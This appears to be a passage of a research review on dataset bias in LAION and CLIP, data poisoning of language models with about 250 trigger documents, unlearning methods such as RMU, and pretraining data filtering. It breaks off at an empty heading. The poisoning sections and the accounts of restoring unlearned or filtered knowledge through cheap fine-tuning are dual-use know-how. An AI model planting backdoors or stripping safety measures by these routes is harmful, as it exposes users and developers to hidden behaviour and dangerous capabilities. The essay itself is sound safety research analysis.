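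The rate also depends on a single classifier, pysentimiento. In a follow-up paper, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) say they know of no research on how it performs across varieties of English or on particular topics, and ask others to repeat the audit with different tools. One of their example captions, about President Biden's spending going to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 for hate, though people could disagree about whether it is hateful. Small errors matter a lot when the true rate is this low. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would make up a third of the rate for LAION-400M. Equal error rates would not create a difference between the two datasets, but the error rates may differ because the larger dataset may contain a different mix of headlines, product names and slang. I think the increase is probably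 real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Filtering the images did not solve the problem either. Of the LAION-2B-en images that scored below the recommended cut-off of 0.5 on LAION's detector for unsafe images, 0.24% still had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful. Some inoffensive pictures had violent sexual captions, which a filter that checks only images can't detect.

### Did models trained on more data become more biased?

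Birhane and colleagues also tested models trained on the two datasets. They used the Chicago Face Database, which holds standardised photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, who stated their own race and gender. Each model had to choose the best of eight labels for each face: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the seven offensive labels in its own test of CLIP.

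| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI's private dataset | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 75.3% |

The model trained on the larger dataset was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, the usual measure, but it labelled more than three-quarters of the Black men as criminals. Developers who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. *Into the LAION's Den* points out that the papers behind ALIGN and LAION's larger collection judged the benefits of scale by accuracy on standard tests.

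The low scores in the second column are hard to interpret, though, because seven of the probe's eight labels are offensive. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so a model may only weakly associate that label with portraits, and it will then often choose an offensive one. This doesn't explain why Black men were so much more likely to get the label "criminal" after the change of dataset.

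The probe also tested only one model design, with one trained model per dataset, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The name of the LAION-2B-en model suggests that it went through about 32 billion pairs in training, against about 13 billion for the LAION-400M model, so the two probably differ in more than their data. Hateful captions rose by only half a caption per thousand, which seems too small to explain a jump from 14% to 77%. Something else in the data or training may have contributed. The probe is good evidence that scale doesn't remove bias, but weaker evidence that scale makes it worse.

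### Does a larger dataset dilute harmful images?

Birhane and colleagues could only compare existing datasets. In experiments on image generators that also measured the effect of filtering, Friedrich and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and its share of unsafe images separately. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe output |
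|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The first and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. They led to unsafe output 20.6% of the time in a dataset of eight million images and 26.2% of the time in a dataset of one million. The first two rows have the same share of unsafe images, though the number differs eightfold, and their results are too close to tell apart. The smallest dataset did worse, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety.

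With a fixed number of training steps, a model goes through a small dataset more often. Each model saw 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so the model in the first row saw unsafe images about 310,000 times and the model in the last row about 2.5 million times. The number of viewings could have been the real cause. To check, the team trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe and then doubled its training. Unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the unsafe share to 1.2% without extra training added 1.6 points.

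That supports their view that the share of unsafe images is what counts, at least in one family of models and with datasets of about a million images or more. Adding more images of the same kind did not dilute the harm, because the number of unsafe images grew along with the number of safe ones. Adding only safe images would have diluted it, but a developer can do that only if they can already filter out the unsafe ones.

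### Why 250 documents were enough

Data poisoning means placing documents in the training data to plant a behaviour in the model. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, and one earlier experiment used 0.1%. On that assumption, a huge dataset is a defence, since most attackers could not supply 0.1% of it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested the assumption by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, from 6 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They tried to plant a harmless behaviour,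 making the models write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave it no protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, they would have had to plant 260 million tokens in the largest model's training data.

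Further experiments suggest that the finding extends beyond gibberish. When Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German instead, success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

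Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers an attacker more places to add documents while the number required stays about the same. They suggest that clean text doesn't protect larger models because those models learn from fewer examples. Filtering a subject out of the training text also had a larger effect in larger models, so scale doesn't make the choice of data less important there either.

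These were simple behaviours, and the largest commercial models train on far more than 260 billion tokens. The study did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives later safety training, and earlier studies give no clear answer. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German switch. The result shows that scale does not protect a model during pretraining, but it does not show that an attacker could corrupt a finished product with 250 documents.

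### How both results can be true

The effect of unsafe images depended on their share of the training data rather than their number, but for planted documents the number mattered and the share didn't. The two teams studied different kinds of model, but there is probably a more basic reason for the difference.

Friedrich and colleagues explain their own result by the way generators learn. Training makes the model imitate its data, so if a larger fraction of the data is unsafe, a larger fraction of the output will be too. This is their interpretation, and they didn't test it separately. A further step, which is an inference from the two papers and not a finding of either, is to apply the same idea to each context instead of to the dataset as a whole:

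share in a context = examples of the behaviour in that context / all examples of that context

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images with captions about people on a beach, and 12 of them, or 1.2%, are unsafe. If a developer adds 7,000 safe beach pictures with similar captions, the unsafe share falls to 0.15%. Now suppose 250 documents contain a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, and gibberish follows it 100% of the time. Adding a billion ordinary documents leaves that share at 100%, because none of them contains the phrase. The model only needs enough examples to learn the connection, which for gibberish took more than 100 and at most 250.

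On this account, clean data dilutes a harm only if it includes examples of a different response to the same situation. It can dilute the effect of most unsafe images, because safe images share their subjects and words, but not the effect of a planted trigger if the attacker chose a phrase that nobody else uses.

The account is incomplete, however. Clean training without the trigger should have left the switch to German intact, but weakened it. Models evidently forget rare things as well as learn them, and the simple ratio leaves that out. It also doesn't explain why image generators trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would plant a trigger in image generators trained on datasets of different sizes, or measure the effect of ordinary toxic text on language models while varying the share and the number of toxic examples separately.

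If the account is roughly right, filters that catch the same share of bad data could give very different protection. A filter that caught 90% of the unsafe images in Friedrich and colleagues' most contaminated dataset would cut their share from 9.6% to about 1%. Near that level, unsafe output was 20.6% instead of 26.4%. A filter that caught 90% of 2,500 planted documents would leave 250.

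## Did unlearning delete what a trained model knew?

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who finds a problem in a finished model would have to train it again. Developers hoped unlearning would be much cheaper, since they could adjust the finished model until it lost the unwanted knowledge. Whether the knowledge is deleted or only hidden matters most when someone else can continue training the model.

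### What the first papers claimed

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Pretraining had taken more than 184,000 hours of chip time, and they reported that about one more hour was enough to "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the altered one wrote "a talking cat and a dragon". The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

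They reported that a few traces remained, such as the wizards' insult "Mudblood", and warned that tests based on prompts could miss cleverer ways of extracting the knowledge. They published the model and invited others to attack it. By March 2024 a reply had appeared, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), whose subtitle says that removing Harry Potter is "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) showed that a model that had supposedly unlearned the books could still identify Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian.

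Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP test of dangerous knowledge, made a similar claim about biology and computer security. They wrote that their method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". In one version of their paper, the method lowered the biology score of Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing gives 25%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

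They ran two further tests to check whether the knowledge was gone. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick the right answers, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a 34-billion-parameter model answer one biology question and one security question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. This result is encouraging, but it rests on only two questions.

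### Gradient ascent and its problems

The simplest way to make a model unlearn a text is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on each token, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise that loss on the unwanted text, so each step makes the correct next token less likely.

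Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from penalizing a model for predicting the text it was meant to forget, and they explained why. Most next tokens in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is". The method also works slowly on what the model knows best, because the push against a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. At *p* = 0.99 the push is 0.01, fifty times weaker than at *p* = 0.5. The model may also replace one correct answer with another name from the books. Once it becomes unlikely to name "Ron" as Harry's best friend, it names "Hermione" instead.

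Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, since −ln *p* can grow without limit. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026), it ruined Pythia-70M, a very small language model, raising its perplexity on other text from 191 to 10,198.

Eldan and Russinovich instead gave the model something else to predict. They trained a second copy further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter, and compared the scores that the two copies gave each possible next token:

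generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

In an invented example with α = 5, a token such as "Ron" that scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced copy ends up at 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while a neutral name that scores 6 in both stays at 6 and becomes the preferred prediction. To get better original scores, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland substitutes such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and ran the model on the substituted text. They then fine-tuned it to make the same generic predictions when it read the real text. They described the goal as forgetting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", but the procedure teaches the model new predictions for the same text and has no step that finds and removes the old knowledge.

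### How RMU works

Li and colleagues' method changes the activations inside the model, and its predictions change as a result. In the version of the paper with the scores above, the method is called CUT and steers activations on hazardous text towards those of a model told that it is a novice. Other researchers took up a version called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which uses a random direction instead. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

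RMU takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer in the lower part of the model and draw a random direction **u** of length one. Multiply it by a number *c*, which sets how far the activations must move, and keep the result fixed.
2. Run hazardous text through the model and push the activation of every token towards *c***u**.
3. Run ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, through the model and through an untouched copy, and pull the two sets of activations together.
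4. Adjust the weights of a few layers to reduce both errors at once, and repeat.

If M(t) is the activation for token *t* in the model under treatment and M₀(t) the activation in the untouched copy, the sum of the forget loss and the retain loss, weighted by α, is

loss = average over forget text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a target that the model can reach. If the activations on hazardous text all equal *c***u**, the first term is zero and no longer changes the model.

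The later layers then receive the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text said. *Forget What Comes Next* proves a version of this for activations in the model's final layer. It shows that a measure of how much these activations depend on the next token is at most a constant times RMU's forget loss, so when the loss is small, the activations carry little information about that token.

The guarantee covers activations, though, and a model stores its knowledge in its weights. RMU changes only a few layers, so the facts may remain intact elsewhere, even if the inputs that used to retrieve them no longer do. Other descriptions of the method are consistent with this. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU reacts strongly to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears, the model's activations are distorted for the rest of the prompt.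 Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, likewise describe the random vector as noise that overwhelms the model and blocks its access to the knowledge.

This also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence from probes. A probe reads activations, which RMU is designed to scramble. A probe that finds nothing shows that the scrambling worked, but the weights could still hold the facts.

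### A test that separates deletion from hiding

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to try to remove the birthdays of 100 invented people from a model. A researcher then retrains the model briefly on 50 of the birthdays and asks for the other 50. The retraining can't teach the model the other 50, because they can't be worked out from the first 50, and a model that never knew them would guess right about once in 365 tries. If the retrained model gets 40 of the 50 right, the birthdays must still have been in its weights after unlearning. If it gets none right, deletion is more plausible, although a different kind of attack might still recover them.

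Retraining on the removed facts themselves is a weaker test, because any model can learn a fact by training on it. To show that the knowledge survived, a researcher would also have to run the same retraining on a model that never learned those facts and find that the unlearned model learns them faster.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, pointed out that earlier work had blurred this distinction. Aengus Lynch and colleagues had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the questions they then asked it. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the answers out of their own retraining text.

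In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then unlearned the material with Eldan and Russinovich's method. When asked which character fights for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". They retrained it on passages that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger" again. In another experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. They then retrained it on only the pairs that left out a particular book by each author, and it could again name one of the missing books, "Le Petit Sultan". The book is invented, so the model could only have learned its title from the text it had supposedly forgotten.

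The missing names came back in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made them harder to recover. More retraining didn't always help, and with the invented authors, success fell after about 40 steps of it. Both experiments removed material that the researchers had only recently trained into the model, and such material may not behave like knowledge from pretraining.

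They therefore tested WMDP's hazardous knowledge as well. They used gradient ascent to unlearn it, then retrained the model on general public information that did not contain the answers. GPT-4 rated how relevant each model's answer was to one question about influenza, and gave the original model 8, the unlearned model 1 and the retrained model 8. The last score does not establish that the answer was correct. The result suggests that dangerous knowledge can return in the same way as the name of a character, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker.

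So the expectation that unlearning completely removes knowledge is wrong for these methods. Hu and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested "simply suppress the model outputs". The experiments do not show that every unlearning method fails, or that heavy unlearning leaves as much knowledge in the model as light unlearning does.

### When does retraining bring knowledge back?

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorted the possible results of unlearning by whether the model kept its other abilities and whether brief retraining restored what it had lost.

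| | Other abilities survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining restores the knowledge | Common | Common |
| Retraining doesn't restore it | The goal, seen in one apparent case | Common |

Researchers tested six main methods on models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, using abstracts of scientific papers, computer code and mathematics as the material to be forgotten. One method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model. It lowered accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on how strongly they applied it. One pass of retraining brought accuracy back to about 77%.

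These numbers are weaker evidence against unlearning than they appear. The retraining used the forgotten material itself, and even a model that had never seen that material could learn from it. Retraining on related or unrelated text also improved the models, but more slowly. The same unlearning method also lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points on material the models were meant to keep, so they had lost some general skill as well as some knowledge. A little retraining could restore that skill even if the models had no deep memory of the forgotten texts.

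Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without retraining, using adversarial prompts, worked examples and quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. All of these failed once the model's general ability had collapsed along with the target knowledge, though retraining could still repair the model. Xu and colleagues reason that attacks that barely change the weights cannot rebuild damaged internal representations. The finding is limited to models that unlearning had broken. In earlier work they cite, quantization alone revived knowledge in models that had passed as successfully unlearned, so the finding is not evidence that a working, unlearned model is safe from compression or clever prompts.

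### Why unrelated training can undo the erasure

Training on something unrelated can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned, which is more surprising than a reminder about Ron bringing back Hermione. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using networks so small that they could read the knowledge off the weights.

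Each network had two layers and learned a logical rule such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs stood for one concept. The researchers erased the network's knowledge of one group, checked that it still recognised the others, and then retrained it in different ways. They counted how many passes through the data the network needed to recognise the erased group 80% of the time again, up to a limit of 60.

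| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased group | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on the other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes (54% of networks never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 passes | None recovered | None recovered |

The task vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. Here the student saw only examples that did not involve the erased group.

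After gradient ascent and the task vector method, the weights pointed in almost exactly the same directions as before the erasure. A small change had stopped the network from recognising the group, so a small change back could undo the erasure. Any disturbance might be enough to do this by accident, or training on the other groups might move the weights back towards their old arrangement.

To find out which, the researchers compared two changes in the weights, the change that would exactly reverse the erasure, *r*, and the change that retraining actually made, *d*. They then split *d* into a part along the same line as *r* and a part at right angles to it:

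parallel fraction = ‖part of *d* along *r*‖ / ‖*d*‖

For groups of four inputs, a change in a random direction would give about 0.42 on average. After the task vector method, retraining on unrelated groups gave between 0.96 and 1.00. The retraining was reversing the change that unlearning had made to the weights, probably because the network uses shared features to recognise several groups, so training on one group repairs features that the others need.

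Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the result for a network that learns logical rules carries over to language models, which are very different. An experiment by Rupa and Andy gives some reason to doubt that it always does. They trained a small language model to recite a secret sentence, then edited it until it stopped. After fifty steps of further training on ordinary text, the probability of the secret was below 0.3%. In an untrained network given the same training, it stayed below 1.6%.

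### Can an outsider still find the secret inside the model?

Rupa and Andy also looked directly for traces of the memorised text. They trained a probe to tell the model's activations on memorised passages from those on similar passages it had not memorised. They then tested the probe on a memorised passage held out from the probe's training, so that it had to detect memorisation in general rather than recognise particular words.

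Rupa and Andy applied five published unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, to their small test model. Four of the methods cut the probability the model gave the secret to about one in 8,000 or far less, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100% after all five. In a separate test, they made four edits of their own to stop the model reciting the secret. After each edit, they trained the model on the secret, and the secret came back in one to three steps.

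The probe only indicates whether the model seems to have memorised a passage and cannot reproduce the text, so calling the secret still "readable" goes too far. The researchers regard the perfect score on the test model with one secret as built into the set-up, since there was only one memorised example to recognise. They got a more informative result from a model with nine secrets, where the probe still scored 100% after they edited the weights that stored the associations. However, an untrained copy of Pythia-70M produced more than half of the average signal that they attribute to memorisation.

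The one to three steps are hard to interpret as well. The paper reports two steps for the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, so differences this small mean little. It also doesn't report how quickly a model that never knew the secret would learn it, and a model that simply learns short sentences fast would give the same result. The result is good evidence that the edits gave no protection against someone who already has the secret, but it doesn't show that the model still knew it.

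### Does training a fresh model work better?

If unlearning only stops a model from showing knowledge that remains in its weights, a developer could train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, then discard the old weights. Knowledge that never shows up in the unlearned model's outputs should not reach the new model.

The experiment by Kodama and colleagues is encouraging. The distilled networks' weights did not resemble those of the originals, which suggests that the networks had started from scratch. None recovered the erased concept when trained on the other concepts, or even on the full original data, which included the erased group. They did learn it when trained on that group alone, but took more than twice as long as the networks treated with gradient ascent.

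In their distillation experiment, Rupa and Andy trained a student model that had memorised the nine secrets to imitate a clean teacher model that never had. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell from about 98% to less than one in 30,000, and it predicted other text as well as the teacher. Yet the probe still identified memorised passages with 92.2% accuracy on the student, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher.

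The likely explanation is that their student was the model that had memorised the secrets, trained further to copy the clean one. Once its outputs matched, nothing in the training pushed the rest of its weights to change. Together, the two experiments suggest that the protection comes from starting with fresh weights, and that imitation alone changes only the model's outputs. Neither study tested this directly, and neither distilled a language model of useful size.

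*Who's Harry Potter?* was attractive because one hour of computing could replace the 184,000 used for pretraining. Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one gives up much of that saving. The developer also has to choose again what a model learns, as they would when filtering its pretraining data.

### What unlearning is still good for

Li and colleagues mainly had in mind models that a company runs on its own computers. Users can't change the weights of such a model, so retraining attacks don't work on it, and unlearning adds a layer of protection behind its refusals. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the original model for approved users, and Rathi and Radford later proposed a similar arrangement for filtering.

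This protection fails if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Hu and colleagues note that a customer could then retrain an unlearned model without having its weights, using text that could look harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that the company apply unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning, before it deploys the model. That seems workable for a company that controls every step, though it could also damage what the customer legitimately wanted to teach the model.

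Prompts also remain a risk, since the Harry Potter questions in Russian needed no access to the weights. Li and colleagues' search for adversarial prompts failed, but it covered only two questions and one method of attack. Their claim about models on a company's servers is therefore still plausible, though their paper did not test it rigorously.

Even when unlearning works, it can damage related knowledge. Li and colleagues' method preserved knowledge of college biology and computer science but sharply reduced knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to its targets.

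The choice of target can also change the model in ways that a test of forgotten knowledge wouldn't reveal. Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with directions for particular concepts. With a random direction, their variant lowered Zephyr's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. With a direction linked to truthfulness, the score fell nearly as far, to 28.2%, and the model's score on one test of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With a direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment, the model's success at recognising negative film reviews dropped from 82.5% to 43.9%. Dang and colleagues think this effect could be a useful tool, but also a hidden risk if someone misuses it.

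How much hidden knowledge matters depends on what the developer promised. A company that wants its chatbot to stop reciting a novel can accept some hidden knowledge as long as it does not release the weights. But if a company has told someone that it deleted their personal data from the model, a low score on a set of prompts is not enough to show that it did.

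## Does knowledge filtered out before training stay out?

Unlearning mostly failed because the knowledge stayed in the weights, where a little retraining could make it usable again. Filtering seemed to avoid that problem, because a model never trained on text about a subject would have no knowledge of it to recover. When O'Brien and colleagues announced *Deep Ignorance*, their experiment on filtering weapons-related biology out of training data, they wrote that even a model whose refusals had been removed would be of little use to an attacker if it were "entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge".

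They expected that an attacker with enough good data could teach a filtered model what it had missed, and hoped that attackers with little data could not. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger claim, that filtered models are robust to fine-tuning attacks because they never saw the missing data. The paper later says to expect partial recovery if an attacker has substantially more data or computing than the half a million tokens it allowed.

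A filtered model almost by definition meets the strong form of the expectation that removed knowledge stays out, since an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how hard that is.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers they had used to build the filter. The attack updated each model's weights about 10,000 times and covered 305 million tokens. All the models got better at the WMDP biology questions, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. This was a demanding test, because the questions cover the same material as the papers.

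For comparison, they used circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activations when it reads harmful text. The protected model returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little retraining. Earlier work had found that protections added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so the team describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant to retraining. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical knowledge, also reported a tenfold advantage for filtering over unlearning.

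The team then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. This undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Filtering therefore gave much better protection than circuit breaking when an attacker had no relevant data or a user retrained a model for a harmless purpose.

One attack, which changed the filtered models' internal activations while they answered, worked surprisingly well. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the version that hides the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the attack.

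### What if someone supplies the missing facts?

A model can also use information from its prompt, such as a document a user pastes in or a page a search tool finds. To test this, the team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question once with the abstract in the prompt and once without it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had left the models without certain facts but still able to read and use new ones. The models with circuit breaking did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But no model, including those with both defences, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

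The team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract. A good score therefore shows that the model can find a fact in a passage, but not that it would help someone who already had the passage. The test did not cover agents that read many papers and plan work from them, which might be much more useful to an attacker.

This weakness could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train one filtered model and let only vetted scientists connect it to a database of sensitive research. The database would supply the missing knowledge, so the company wouldn't need to train a second model.

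### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This estimate is uncertain because the $200,000 also covered writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. They also say it is not well understood how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

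In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) directly measured the cost of computing. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as language models predict words. They help with biological research, and their developers usually publish the weights. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins.

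Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions of other proteins. The team then trained the filtered models on the withheld data until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The retrained models became slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but by less than a tenth as much as they had improved on viral ones.

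Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that it would cost less than $100 to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter. Their calculation goes as follows:

- O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four of their fine-tuning runs. That makes 34 chip-hours.
- Two of the runs changed all the weights, and the other two used a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. One run of the first kind would take nearly 10 chip-hours.
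- At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost about $50.

This is a good estimate of what the attack cost to run, but the attack did not fully succeed, because the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one after all 305 million tokens. Full recovery could cost more than $50, or less if someone found a better method. Even at ten times the price, a great many people could afford the computing, so the expectation that nobody could bring back filtered knowledge cheaply is wrong about computing costs.

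The estimate assumes that a suitable dataset already exists, which Maiwald and colleagues say may not be true. They add that some attackers may lack the skills to fine-tune a language model. Their experiment left out the cost of finding and preparing data, a reasonable omission for proteins because most relevant data is public. They conclude that filtering needs to be combined with limits on access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

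### DETER and active suppression

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that a filtered model can be taught medicine with surprisingly little text. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted how many fine-tuning tokens a model needed to predict other PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

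They also tried a stronger defence. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model, but here the model kept learning from ordinary text between the ascent steps. The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, it took to match the unfiltered model.

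| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With filtering alone, the requirement for the largest model was 0.10 million tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Suppression raised it twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. That is a big improvement, but still only 0.010% of the model's pretraining text. Suppression also increased the largest model's loss on biology exam answers, from 0.44 above the unfiltered model's with filtering alone to 0.59 above.

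Glarou and Jaggi did each pretraining run only once, and they used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model to limit the damage to its general abilities. This makes the comparison between sizes imperfect, but a twentyfold difference is too big for these limitations to explain.

Applying RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, to the filtered models raised the requirement by only 30% to 50%. This agrees with other evidence that unlearning can be reversed quickly, but because these models had already been trained on filtered data, it doesn't show whether filtering or unlearning works better alone.

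### Does ignorance explain slow learning?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models learn slowly because they lack knowledge. Different sets of weights can give the same answers to every prompt but change at different speeds during fine-tuning, so how fast a model learns depends partly on which set it has.

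The team converted the models into equivalent forms, which took little compute and no data, then trained each version on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions it trained on | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, converted to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
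| Unfiltered, converted to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of the form of the weights, and that filtering may give little or no protection once this is taken into account. The table only partly supports this. After conversion, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on, but a model can memorise those. On new questions, a better test of knowledge, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. The remaining gap could be chance, since each figure averages three runs and the filtered model's score varied by about five points. The attack was very short, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

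Their theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that an attacker will need at least a certain number of steps, and bases this guarantee only on how much information about a subject the model contains. All equivalent forms contain the same amount of information, so

guaranteed number of steps ≤ number needed for the fastest equivalent form

That number can be very small. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple artificial model that contains no information about its target and still learns it in a single step. A developer therefore can't prove that a model is hard to retrain just by showing that it lacks the knowledge, though this example doesn't show that real filtered models learn quickly.

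### Why the studies seem to disagree

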